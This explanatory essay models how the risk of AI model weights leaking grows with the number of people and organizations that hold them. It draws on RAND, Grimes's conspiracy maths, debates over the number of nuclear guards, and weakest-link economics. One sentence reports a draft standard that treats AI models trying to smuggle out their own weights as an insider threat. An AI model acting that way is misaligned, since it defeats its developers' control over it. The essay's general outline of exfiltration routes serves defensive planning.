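# How the number of people and organizations with access to AI model weights affects the risk of a leak

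## What access to model weights is, and how a holder can lose them

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in a long series of steps, and turns the result back into text. Engineers write these steps, called the architecture, in a fairly small amount of code. Computers adjust the weights repeatedly during training to fit a very large body of text, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. The weights of the most capable models take up a terabyte of storage or more.

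A model is useful only if someone can access its weights. Engineers train and repair the model, researchers study it, and technicians run the servers that handle customers' requests. A program may also divide the work among several organizations, called performers, such as companies, universities or national laboratories. Each additional person or organization with access adds another way for the weights to leak. How quickly the risk rises as access expands is harder to say, and depends on what "access" means and how people lose the weights.

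### Why nobody can call a copy back

In its study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the policy research organization RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might even work it out from the weights.

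A developer whose model weights are stolen still has the original file but can't control the copy. When the developer serves the model to customers, it can log their requests, refuse dangerous ones, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. None of these measures affect a copy on someone else's computers, and whoever has that copy can make more. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), leaked weights also make it easier to find inputs that trick any system using the same model, including the developer's own service, and to extract confidential information from the model's training data.

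Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. RAND observes that guarding particular copies of such a model is pointless, so leaks matter for models that their owners mean to keep closed. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

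Model weights are harder to steal than a password because they can take up a terabyte. Defenders can exploit this with an output limit, a cap on how much data may leave the system that holds the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reasons that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Compressing the legitimate traffic lets the defender set the cap lower still, since ordinary text compresses far more than weights do. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which covers safeguards the company introduced in May 2025, describes a related control. Anthropic limits the rate of outbound traffic, so that an attempt to move a very large file shows up as unusual bandwidth use and its security systems can block it. It expects the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights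 out unnoticed, even after breaking deep into its systems.

The number of people with access affects how well an output quota protects the weights. RAND suggests, as an example, that each approved researcher might receive a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but a thief who controlled fifty researchers' accounts would need 20 months. A thief may also not need the whole file, because a copy that stores each number less precisely still performs decently, and a fraction of the weights might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises planners to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. At 100 gigabytes, fifty accounts would need two months. For this reason, RAND pairs the quota with a hard limit on how many accounts receive one.

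### What "access" covers

Most people who use an AI model have access to it only through an interface, where they send text and receive text. Developers also let customers adapt a model to their own purposes through an interface, a service called fine-tuning, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Interface access still carries some risk. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the table that converts words into numbers. When RAND asked experts whether someone could extract a whole model this way, their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A customer can also train an imitation on the model's answers. But interface users have no direct access to the file that holds the weights, so their number is a poor guide to the chance that the file itself leaks. That chance depends on access holders,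 the people or accounts that can read the weights, copy them, or run code on them.

To run code on the weights, a researcher uploads a program, which works on the model inside the developer's system and returns results. The risk is that the results reveal the weights. RAND gives the example of a program that returns one weight on request. It looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times gets the whole model. A program that lets the researcher choose how to score the model's output, and returns the score, can also leak the weights, though less obviously. Reviewers who look only for a "copy" command will miss both, which is one reason to back up the review with an output limit.

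Permission to read the weights file is a much larger grant, because anyone who can open the weights can copy them elsewhere, which RAND considers trivial. Yet a good deal of work seems to need this access. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) assumes full access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for the most sensitive models, lists training, fine-tuning, interpretability and routine operation of the model as tasks that require it. The draft would confine these tasks to "Weight Enclaves", sealed-off parts of the network that each sit in a single building, run only code that the organization has tested and signed, and have a physical cap on outgoing data. For researchers who need complete freedom, RAND describes a cruder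 arrangement in which they work in a room with no outside connections and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves, so they can read everything but take away only what they can remember or write on paper.

Authority to copy the weights is a separate kind of access. A developer that opens a new data center has to copy the model there, and someone must be able to order the copy. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each one. Every copy then needs its own protection for as long as it exists.

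Administrators are easy to overlook because they may not be on any list of model users, but they run the machines, reset passwords and change other people's permissions. Several experts told RAND that even well-defended organizations often have a few people with "break glass" access, meaning emergency powers that may include every encryption key. Some of them work in legal or compliance departments and are less practiced than engineers at spotting an attack. Effective access therefore includes everyone and every account that can reach the weights in practice, including those who could grant themselves permission, and it can be much wider than the official list.

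An account can also belong to an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues classify AI models that might try to smuggle out their own weights as a distinct form of insider threat, and expect much the same defenses to work against these models as against foreign states.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, describe similar levels of access by color. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels and ties them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The levels are black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access, and white-box access with comprehensive information. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes another level, "de facto white-box", for evaluators who can run any process they like on a model without copying its parameters. Evaluators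 with either kind of white-box access count as access holders, and those with black-box access do not. Only full white-box access lets an evaluator reach the weight file.

### Three ways to lose the file

A malicious insider is a person with legitimate access who deliberately steals or leaks the weights, such as an engineer with a grudge who copies them to a private server in the week before she resigns. The insider may have started out loyal. RAND points out that a foreign agency seldom has to reveal itself to the employee it recruits, and can shape its story to the employee's beliefs. Its recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or claim to have a plan to slow AI down to someone who fears it is moving too fast. When more people have access, the recruiter has more people to choose from. One defense is the two-person rule, which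 requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, and Anthropic lists two-party authorization among the measures that protect its weights. Even so, in May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, to exclude both sophisticated insiders and insiders controlled by a state from the scope of the security standard then in force. It has since rewritten the policy, but the amendment shows how hard Anthropic thought it was to stop these insiders.

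An honest holder can still lose a login. For example, a researcher might type his password into a forged sign-in page, letting a stranger use his account to download the weights. The stranger looks like the researcher to the system, so the controls that restrain a dishonest employee also restrain a thief posing as an honest one. RAND uses this point to argue for hardening the interfaces through which even trusted staff reach the weights. An attacker can also choose whom to target, and with fifty holders needs to fool only the most tired or distracted one.

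A configuration error can expose a copy of the weights even if nobody inside the organization tries to steal them. For example, a technician might set a backup folder to "public" by mistake, and a stranger might find the weights in it. Stray copies add to the risk. RAND lists leftover training files and "temporary" duplicates that a researcher forgot, which the security team does not watch because it does not know they exist. As an example of the danger, RAND cites an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that was later stolen.

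The risk from malicious insiders and stolen logins grows with the number of people who have access. The risk from configuration errors grows with the number of copies, sites and systems, so fifty more researchers working on one well-kept copy may add little to it, while a second organization with its own copy adds a new set of settings to get wrong. RAND describes 38 ways to get at weights, including unknown software flaws, tampered equipment and armed break-ins, and several would work about as well against a laboratory with five holders as against one with fifty. Part of the risk therefore remains however short the access list is.

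### Fifty holders or five hundred

Suppose one program keeps its weights at a single laboratory, where 50 staff have access, and another gives a copy to each of ten performers, with 50 access holders each and 500 in all. How much more likely is a leak from the larger program?

If each performer holding the weights adds the same small risk regardless of the others, a leak is about ten times as likely with ten performers as with one. It might instead be more than ten times as likely, because ten performers also have to send files to one another, connect their networks and trust one another's staff, and a larger program may attract more determined attackers. A third possibility is that the number of performers hardly matters and the risk depends on the one with the poorest security. In that case, nine organizations with excellent security and one careless one are about as exposed as the careless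 one alone.

The comparison changes both the number of people and the number of organizations. Adding a single laboratory with 500 holders to the comparison would separate the two effects. If that laboratory were about as likely to leak the weights as the ten performers, the number of people would be the main cause of the risk. If it were much less likely to, the main cause would be the performers' extra copies, administrators and security teams.

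The sensible measure for any of these programs is the probability of at least one leak in a year. One escaped copy does nearly all the damage, so a second leak of the same model adds little, and the average number of leaks would be misleading. The measure needs a time span because exposure accumulates. Fifty people with access for one year and five people with access for ten both add up to fifty person-years, and records of insider crime usually give rates per person per year. A yearly probability also accounts for repeated attempts. The experts RAND consulted scored the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND warns that where many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score suggests.

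That probability is hard to measure from past events because any record omits the leaks nobody noticed. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, and a thief who wants to use the model quietly has no reason to announce the theft, so the known leaks are likely to be the ones where someone posted the weights online. RAND found that, in espionage generally, most of the long-running intrusions typical of state hackers go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Any count of known leaks is therefore a lower bound, and a count of zero is weak evidence of safety.

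Undetected leaks can distort a comparison between programs less than they distort an absolute figure. If half of all leaks go unseen in both small and large programs, the ratio between the two is still right. But detection rates may well differ. A program with ten performers has ten security teams of unequal skill, and the team most likely to lose a file is probably also the least likely to notice.

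## What probability models predict when people are added

The simplest way to compare fifty holders with five hundred is to give each the same small chance of causing a leak in a year and calculate the chance that at least one does. That chance grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. But the method assumes that holders have no effect on one another, and without that assumption the risk can grow more slowly or much faster.

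### When holders act independently

Let p be the chance that a particular holder causes a leak within a year, and N the number of holders. Each holder gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − p. If one holder's conduct has no bearing on another's, the chance that two of them both get through is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

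1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses p = 1 in 10,000, a round number for illustration. Records of caught insiders are a better guide to the real value. The last column is p times N, the risk if it grew in strict proportion to N.

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | p × N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 50% |

Up to about 1,000 holders, the two columns nearly match, so the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. By these figures, a program with 50 holders has a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, and one with 500 has a 4.9% chance, 9.8 times as high.

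The columns diverge at 5,000 holders. The program averages half a leak a year, but that average includes years when two or three holders leak, and the extra leaks don't raise the chance of at least one. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 holders therefore raises the chance from 39% to 63% instead of doubling it. This leveling off offers little reassurance, because it begins only when a leak is already likely. It also depends on p as much as on N. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance would reach 39% with only 500 holders.

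Exposure adds up in person-years, so a hundred holders over ten years run the same 9.5% risk as a thousand holders over one year.

The formula still works when holders have different chances of causing a leak. If those chances are small, the program's risk is roughly their sum, so each new holder adds about their own p. Ten administrators at 1 in 1,000 each would add as much risk as a hundred researchers at 1 in 10,000 each. A head count can therefore mislead if new holders differ from existing ones.

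### When holders share the same risk

Assuming that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's is convenient but probably wrong. A company hires most of its staff through one process, checks their backgrounds in one way and puts them under the same few managers. An ineffective background check therefore affects all of them. A company decision that outrages many of its staff can also make many of them a little more likely to leak at the same time.

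Suppose a planner thinks her company's culture and screening are equally likely to be good or bad. Every holder's p is 0 if they are good and 2 in 10,000 if they are bad, so the average is still 1 in 10,000, as before. With 5,000 holders, the chance of a leak is zero in the good case and 63% in the bad one. The planner's overall probability of a leak is therefore 32%, lower than the 39% she would get by assuming that each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking.

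The chance of at least one leak falls because the leaks cluster. Both versions average half a leak a year, but with shared risk every leak happens at the bad company. That company often has two or more in a year, and the extra leaks don't raise the chance of having at least one. The difference grows with the number of holders. With 100 holders, the chance is 0.99% under shared risk and 1.00% under independent risk. With 50,000, independent risk makes a leak almost certain, while shared risk can never push the chance above 50%, because the company is good half the time.

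That shouldn't reassure the planner much, because it mostly reflects what she doesn't know. Her company is either good or bad, and if it is bad, her risk is 63%. After a year in which none of the 5,000 people leaked (assuming a leak would have come to light), the probability that the company is good rises from 50% to 73%, and the chance of a leak in the following year falls to about 17%. If someone does leak, she knows that the company is bad and that the next year's chance is 63%. If holders were independent and she already knew p, neither a leak nor a year without one would change her estimate of the risk from the people who remain.

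Engineers face the same difficulty with machines. Darby (2011), of Sandia National Laboratories, noted in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* that the limits on acceptable failure rates for American nuclear weapons assumed that each weapon fails independently. As the stockpile ages, one kind of decay could disable many weapons together, so he extended the limits to cover failures with a common cause.

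### When two people must act together

A two-person rule changes the growth more sharply. Suppose that the rule covers every copy of the weights, and that each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. The thieves now need at least two dishonest holders. To find the chance that a program has two, subtract the chance of having none and the chance of having exactly one:

1 − (1 − p)^N − N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

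The chance that the list contains at least two dishonest holders is about 0.5% with 100 holders and 26% with 1,000, so ten times as many people bring 57 times the risk. The risk grows faster than the list because a leak in this model takes a pair of dishonest holders, and the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 to 499,500. As long as dishonest holders are rare, doubling the list roughly quadruples the risk.

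Without the rule, the chance that the program has at least one dishonest holder is 9.5% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. The rule still reduces the risk at both sizes, by a factor of about twenty with 100 people and slightly more than two with 1,000.

All of this assumes that the two dishonest holders find each other, which may be the hardest part of the theft. An engineer who wants to steal the weights has to sound out colleagues, and if he approaches an honest one, he reveals his plan. For two people who each decide alone to steal, 26% is therefore too high. The overestimate is smaller if a foreign agency recruited both, because the agency can introduce them.

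A program can also make it harder for two dishonest holders to work together by restricting who may approve whose requests. If it divides its holders into fixed teams of ten and lets only teammates approve requests, both dishonest holders must be on the same team.

| Holders | One dishonest holder is enough | Any two holders can collude | Two from the same team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% | 0.045% |
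| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 0.45% |

With fixed teams, the program of 1,000 people is about as safe as a program of 100 in which anyone may approve anyone. Risk again grows in proportion to the number of people, since each new team adds the same small risk. How fast risk grows under a two-person rule therefore depends on how many partners each person can choose from. But ten people who work together every day have more time to discover that they share a grievance.

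Shared culture also weakens the rule, which relies on there not being a second dishonest holder. Suppose again that the planner is uncertain, and that p is either 0 or 2 in 1,000 for everyone. With 100 holders, the chance of at least two dishonest ones rises from 0.46% to 0.87%. The same bunching that made a first leak less likely makes a second dishonest holder more likely.

### Fitting a model to real secrets

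These formulas need a value for p. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to estimate one from real secrets. He wanted to know whether a fake moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay hidden. He assumed that the conspirators mostly try to keep quiet, that a single leak from any of them, deliberate or accidental, exposes the plot, and that leaks are rare and independent.

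He began with the formula above and used it as a yearly rate of failure, φ:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If failures arrive at a steady average rate of φ a year, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−φt), where e is about 2.718. The chance L that the secret has failed by then is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM, a program through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service studied African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them for decades after it had become a known cure. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic testing at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance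 of having failed had reached at least one half. Putting L = 0.5 into the equation and solving for p gives a lower limit:

p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. The results were:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

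Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to favor the conspirators. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.68 years. He also calculated that to keep the chance of exposure below 5%, a secret can be shared by about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years or 125 for a century. Each of these limits comes to roughly 12,500 person-years, so in the model, doubling the number of people who share a secret halves the time it can be kept at the same risk.

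From this, Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". His lowest estimate doesn't really support "quickly". At 4 in a million, 1,000 people have about a 4% chance of exposure over ten years, and that chance would take about 170 years to reach 50%. At the FBI rate, it would take about three years. His claim therefore holds if 5% is already too much risk, or if the true rate is much higher than the one he chose.

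### What the critics found

In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objected that three cases are hardly enough to extrapolate from, and that all three are American, two of them from agencies where keeping secrets is part of the job. The FBI estimate is also about sixty times as high as the other two, so for a program with 500 holders, the lowest rate gives a yearly risk of 0.2% and the highest gives 11%.

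Every case Grimes used is also a secret that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can count the secrets people have successfully kept. Calculating a leak rate requires both the number of leaks and all the person-years in which nobody leaked. If nine programs of the same size and length had stayed secret for every one that Grimes counted, his estimates would be about ten times too high. Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might inflate p, but thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it.

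The head count was the most important of those choices, and it pushes the estimate the other way. For PRISM, Grimes used the entire staff of the NSA, while Robbins thought that only hundreds or even tens of people might have known of it. With 300 people instead of 30,000, p becomes about 400 in a million. The FBI figure of 500 covers its whole forensic staff, but only 28 agents did the hair analysis behind the scandal, and with 28 people p would be above 4,000 in a million. Hagen argues that the size of an institution does not even roughly indicate how many of its people could discover and reveal a particular secret. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted its whole workforce instead of the people with effective access to the weights. Nobody can say whether the missing successes or the inflated head counts distort the estimate more, so I would not treat "4 in a million"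 as a measurement.

Grimes's formula also understates the risk for very large groups. He used φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as the average number of failures a year, which can. Under his formula, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have only a 63% chance of coming out in its first year and would need three years to reach 95%. If the rate is N × p instead, the NASA hoax reaches a 95% chance of exposure in about 1.8 years rather than 3.68. The two versions nearly agree for a program with a few hundred holders.

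Another error led to a published correction. Grimes had also modeled secrets whose keepers die off or disappear, and some of his curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula that only works for a constant one. He agreed, and the journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that the main conclusions still held because they rested on groups of constant size.

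In March, Grimes (2016) published *Correction*, which replaced φt with the sum (strictly, the integral) of the rate over the whole period. In the original paper, a one-off conspiracy whose members are 40 on average and gradually die passes a 5% risk of exposure at around 650 people. The corrected threshold is 1,328 people for a 5% risk within ten years. The original figure had no time limit, so the larger number does not mean that secrets are safer. Grimes notes that the corrected equations make exposure more likely overall.

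The corrected form is also the right one for an access list that grows and shrinks. If 500 people have access for one month, they add about 42 person-years, not 500. A retired official can reveal a secret for the rest of her life, but a researcher who loses access without having copied the weights can't leak them. Removing people from the access list therefore reduces the risk of a leak, whereas removing people from a conspiracy does not.

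In other respects weights are more exposed than secrets. A stolen copy of the weights works whether or not anyone believes the thief, while a person who reveals a conspiracy has to convince people. Hagen lists several who failed to, including Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who in 2006 described his company's cooperation with the NSA, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney. Hagen says Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Buxtun made repeated attempts before anyone took notice. Because some leaks did not lead to exposure, the rate that Grimes fitted to exposures underestimates how often people leak.

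The motives differ as well. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were all trying to stop something they thought was wrong. Hagen cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who objects that none of them was a conspirator, because they worked in or for the institutions and came across what others were doing. Their cases are some evidence about staff who might leak on principle, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who sells a file to a foreign government.

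### When adding guards adds insiders

So far, each additional person has only added risk. But some people with access to weights are there to protect them, such as security engineers, approvers and the administrators who watch the logs. Whether more of these people make a program safer is an old question in nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Stanford's summary of *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes adding guards as the simplest and most tempting solution, but one that can increase the risks it is meant to reduce.

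Sagan starts from redundancy, the engineering practice of installing spare parts so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. In his example, adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire, which may destroy the plane even if the others are working. Similarly, an added guard may stop a thief, but may also steal. In his reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that adding guards raises the chance that one of them is working with the attackers. Sagan and Bunn later co-wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which includes a 2011 case in which a chief bodyguard, trusted by the family for seven years, killed the man he protected.

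Most people with access to model weights add to the risk of a leak without helping to prevent one. A tenth interpretability researcher, for example, could leak the weights but doesn't protect them from the other nine. Sagan's trade-off, in which each added person brings both protection and risk, applies to people whose job is security and to approvers under a two-person rule.

Sagan gave two other reasons why adding guards can backfire. One is shirking, where people take less care because they believe others are checking too. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. The other is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take greater risks. For example, a developer with a good output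 limit might grant access more freely.

Shirking can seriously weaken the two-person rule, because an approver who doesn't check requests won't stop a thief. In the earlier example, a program has 100 holders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal. If each dishonest holder makes one improper request and approvers wave through one such request in twenty, the program has a 0.5% chance of a theft by someone acting alone. That is about the same as the chance that it has at least two dishonest holders who could collude. With 1,000 holders, the chance of a theft by someone acting alone is 4.9%, and the chance of having at least two dishonest holders is 26%. Careless approval may therefore be as big a problem as conspiracy in a small program, and the risk from it grows in proportion to the number of holders.

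It is unclear how strong the effect of shirking is. Sagan gave the example of a single guard who is 75% effective, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the best number, with a combined effectiveness of 84% if they act independently, and six provide no protection. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a constant. With a constant of 0.85, combined effectiveness rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly, while with 0.95 it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because people with long experience of protecting such sites use large guard forces. Another respondent, Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to the problem.

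A more general problem is that p itself may rise with N. Bunn described how an organization that has to hire many guards quickly may shorten its background checks, lower its standards and cut training. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants were already doing this. If an AI program grew from 100 holders to 1,000 and its average p rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, its yearly risk would go from 1.0% to 18%, even without collusion.

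Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated an organization that hires guards to improve its security. In an earlier draft, he multiplied the number of guards by the chance that each is an infiltrator, and let that chance rise as the force outgrew the organization's ability to supervise it. Managers in the simulation respond to any shortfall in security by hiring. Security improves at first, but before it reaches the level they want, infiltrators begin to reduce it, and the managers keep hiring until they reach the limit of their budget. Shirking made things worse, while overcompensation did not cause a reversal on its own. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while the force grows. Ghaffarzadegan used simulation partly because real data on security are hard to obtain, so his model shows that this cycle of hiring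 and declining security is possible, but not that it happens.

Bunn also saw advantages in larger groups, since a very small one may not have enough people on duty to apply a two-person rule. Suppose ten holders each work alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one of them is a thief who can act is 1.0%. If the program doubles the list to twenty and can then require two people for every copy, the chance that it has a pair who could collude is 0.019%, about one fiftieth as high. In this example, adding people makes the weights safer, provided that the program uses them to enforce the rule. Bunn also wrote that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, while one among twenty makes little difference. That reasoning doesn't carry over to weights, because honest colleagues can't overpower a thief who has already copied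 the file.

Bunn's main complaint was that there was no public data on how strong any of these effects are at a given size, and that their strength couldn't be worked out from first principles alone. He proposed collecting the data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo. People outside the guard force would design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to test seriously whether they shirk. An AI developer could run a cheaper equivalent by having testers submit improper requests to copy weights and counting how many the second approver lets through as the list of holders grows.

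## What changes when the weights are held by several organizations

When several performers each hold a full copy of the weights, a thief needs only one of them. Each performer has its own chance of a leak in a year, which depends on its staff, as in the formula for a single organization, and also on the copy, servers and settings that it looks after. Call that chance q. If events at one performer have no bearing on the others, the same reasoning carries over, with a separate q for each of the n performers. The chance of at least one leak is:

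1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

### One careless performer or ten average ones

Suppose that nine organizations in a program each have a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, and that a tenth, careless one has a 10% chance. The probability that none of the nine has a leak is 0.995^9, or about 0.956, and the probability that the tenth doesn't is 0.9. The product is 0.86, so the program has a 14% chance of a leak that year. The table shows how much various improvements would reduce that chance.

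| Change | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Halve the risk at all nine careful performers | 12% |
| Halve the risk at the careless performer | 9.2% |
| Bring the careless performer down to 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Remove the careless performer | 4.4% |

Improving security at nine organizations reduces the risk of a leak less than half as much as the same proportional improvement at the one careless organization. Bringing the careless organization up to the others' level reduces the risk almost as much as expelling it, which matters if the program needs its work.

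If all ten performers instead had the same risk, 1.45%, which is the average in the first program, the chance of a leak would hardly change, at 13.6%. But removing any one performer would lower it only to 12.3%, and the program would have to drop seven of the ten to reach 4.3%. The risk here depends on the number of performers, not mainly on any one of them. A planner who knows only the average can't tell whether one performer accounts for most of the risk.

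### When the thief chooses the target

Any performer can have dishonest employees or badly configured backups, so those risks accumulate across the program. An outside thief, however, can choose which performers to attack. Let q now be the chance that a break-in at a given performer would succeed, and suppose that one thief appears during the year. The thief might try every performer, or might make only one attempt, either on the easiest target or on one picked at random.

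| Program | Tries every performer | Picks the easiest | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One performer at 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten performers at 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nine at 0.5% and one at 10% | 14% | 10% | 1.45% |

A hundred equally secure organizations are no riskier than one if a thief can make only one attempt, but the chance of a leak is 39% if the thief tries them all. If one organization is careless, its security matters far more than the number of organizations when the thief can identify it, and much less when the thief can't.

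Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, analyze a "weakest-target" game in which the attacker hits only the least protected party. They think the model fits attackers with limited skills, or those who gain little from each machine, such as spammers. They also apply it to insiders, since a disgruntled employee can easily work out where a little effort would do the most damage. Weights are worth more to an attacker than a machine for sending spam, so a foreign intelligence service that failed at the least protected organization would have good reason to try the next, unless the failure had exposed it.

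### Adding performers from a mixed pool

A program seldom knows in advance which organizations will be careless. Suppose that one in ten organizations has a 10% risk of a leak, the rest have a 0.5% risk, and the program can't tell them apart when choosing. If it chooses n organizations, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − 0.9^n, which rises from 10% with one organization to about 41% with five.

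| Performers | Chance that at least one is careless | Leak risk if the thief picks the easiest | Leak risk if the thief tries all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 88% | 8.8% | 25% |

The number of performers therefore matters even if a thief makes only one attempt, because each added performer might be a careless one. The risk levels off at 10%, the risk for a careless performer, because no one in the pool is worse than that. Grossklags and colleagues give the general formula. If F is the chance that one party's protection is at or below some level, the chance that the least protected of N parties is at or below that level is 1 − (1 − F)^N.

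Real programs don't pick organizations at random, but choosing carefully doesn't necessarily remove the effect. If a program recruits the best-defended organizations first, each one it adds becomes its new weakest member. Inspecting applicants before admitting them helps more. If inspectors turned away four in five careless applicants, the chance that a group of ten organizations included a careless one would fall from 65% to about 20%.

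### What each performer has reason to spend

An organization's risk of a leak depends partly on how much it chooses to spend on security. Economists treat shared security as a public good, meaning something that benefits a whole group whoever pays for it, and they usually worry about free riding, where each member leaves the spending to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the severity of this problem depends on how individual efforts combine. If they simply add up, members can rely on one another's spending. If the group gets only the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each member looks after one link, a strong link can't make up for a weak one, and underspending is considerably milder. If only the largest contribution counts, underspending is worse than usual. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest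 Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that experimental results strongly agreed with the theory.

The weakest-link rule applies when a thief targets the organization that is easiest to steal from. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes this rule for computer systems whose owners each weigh their own costs and benefits. No owner gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so in the best stable outcome, the owner with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the reliability of the whole system. Worse stable outcomes are possible, because if everyone expects low effort, nobody has a reason to exceed it.

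Suppose that a leak would cost each performer one unit of money, and that x units of effort cut the risk to e^(−x), so each further unit removes the same share of the remaining risk. A performer that pays c per unit of effort will add effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves. This happens when e^(−x) = c, so the performer accepts a risk of c. Let nine performers have c = 0.005 and the tenth, perhaps a university without a security team, have c = 0.10. Alone, the nine would each accept a 0.5% risk and the tenth would accept 10%. If the risk depends only on the performer that makes the least effort, all ten settle at 10%, because more effort by the nine would not reduce it.

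Varian showed that the best level for the group depends on its average cost, here 0.0145, so the ten would do best at a risk of 1.45%. When they choose for themselves, they accept about seven times that risk. As a group admits more members from a pool with varied costs, its highest cost tends to rise while its average stays about the same, so Varian concluded that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. If all the members have the same costs, the average equals the highest, and they choose the best level for the group however many there are.

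That last result holds only if the weakest link alone decides the outcome. If a thief tries every performer, the risks roughly add up. Ten identical performers with c = 0.005, each counting only its own loss, would each accept a 0.5% risk, or 4.9% for the whole program. But a leak at any one of them harms all ten, so the best level for the group is about 0.05% at each performer, or 0.5% for the program. The gap between the two levels grows with the number of performers. Kunreuther and Heal described this problem in 2003 as interdependent security, where one party's poor protection raises its neighbors' risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the idea to explain why financial firms that use AI agents under-invest in security.

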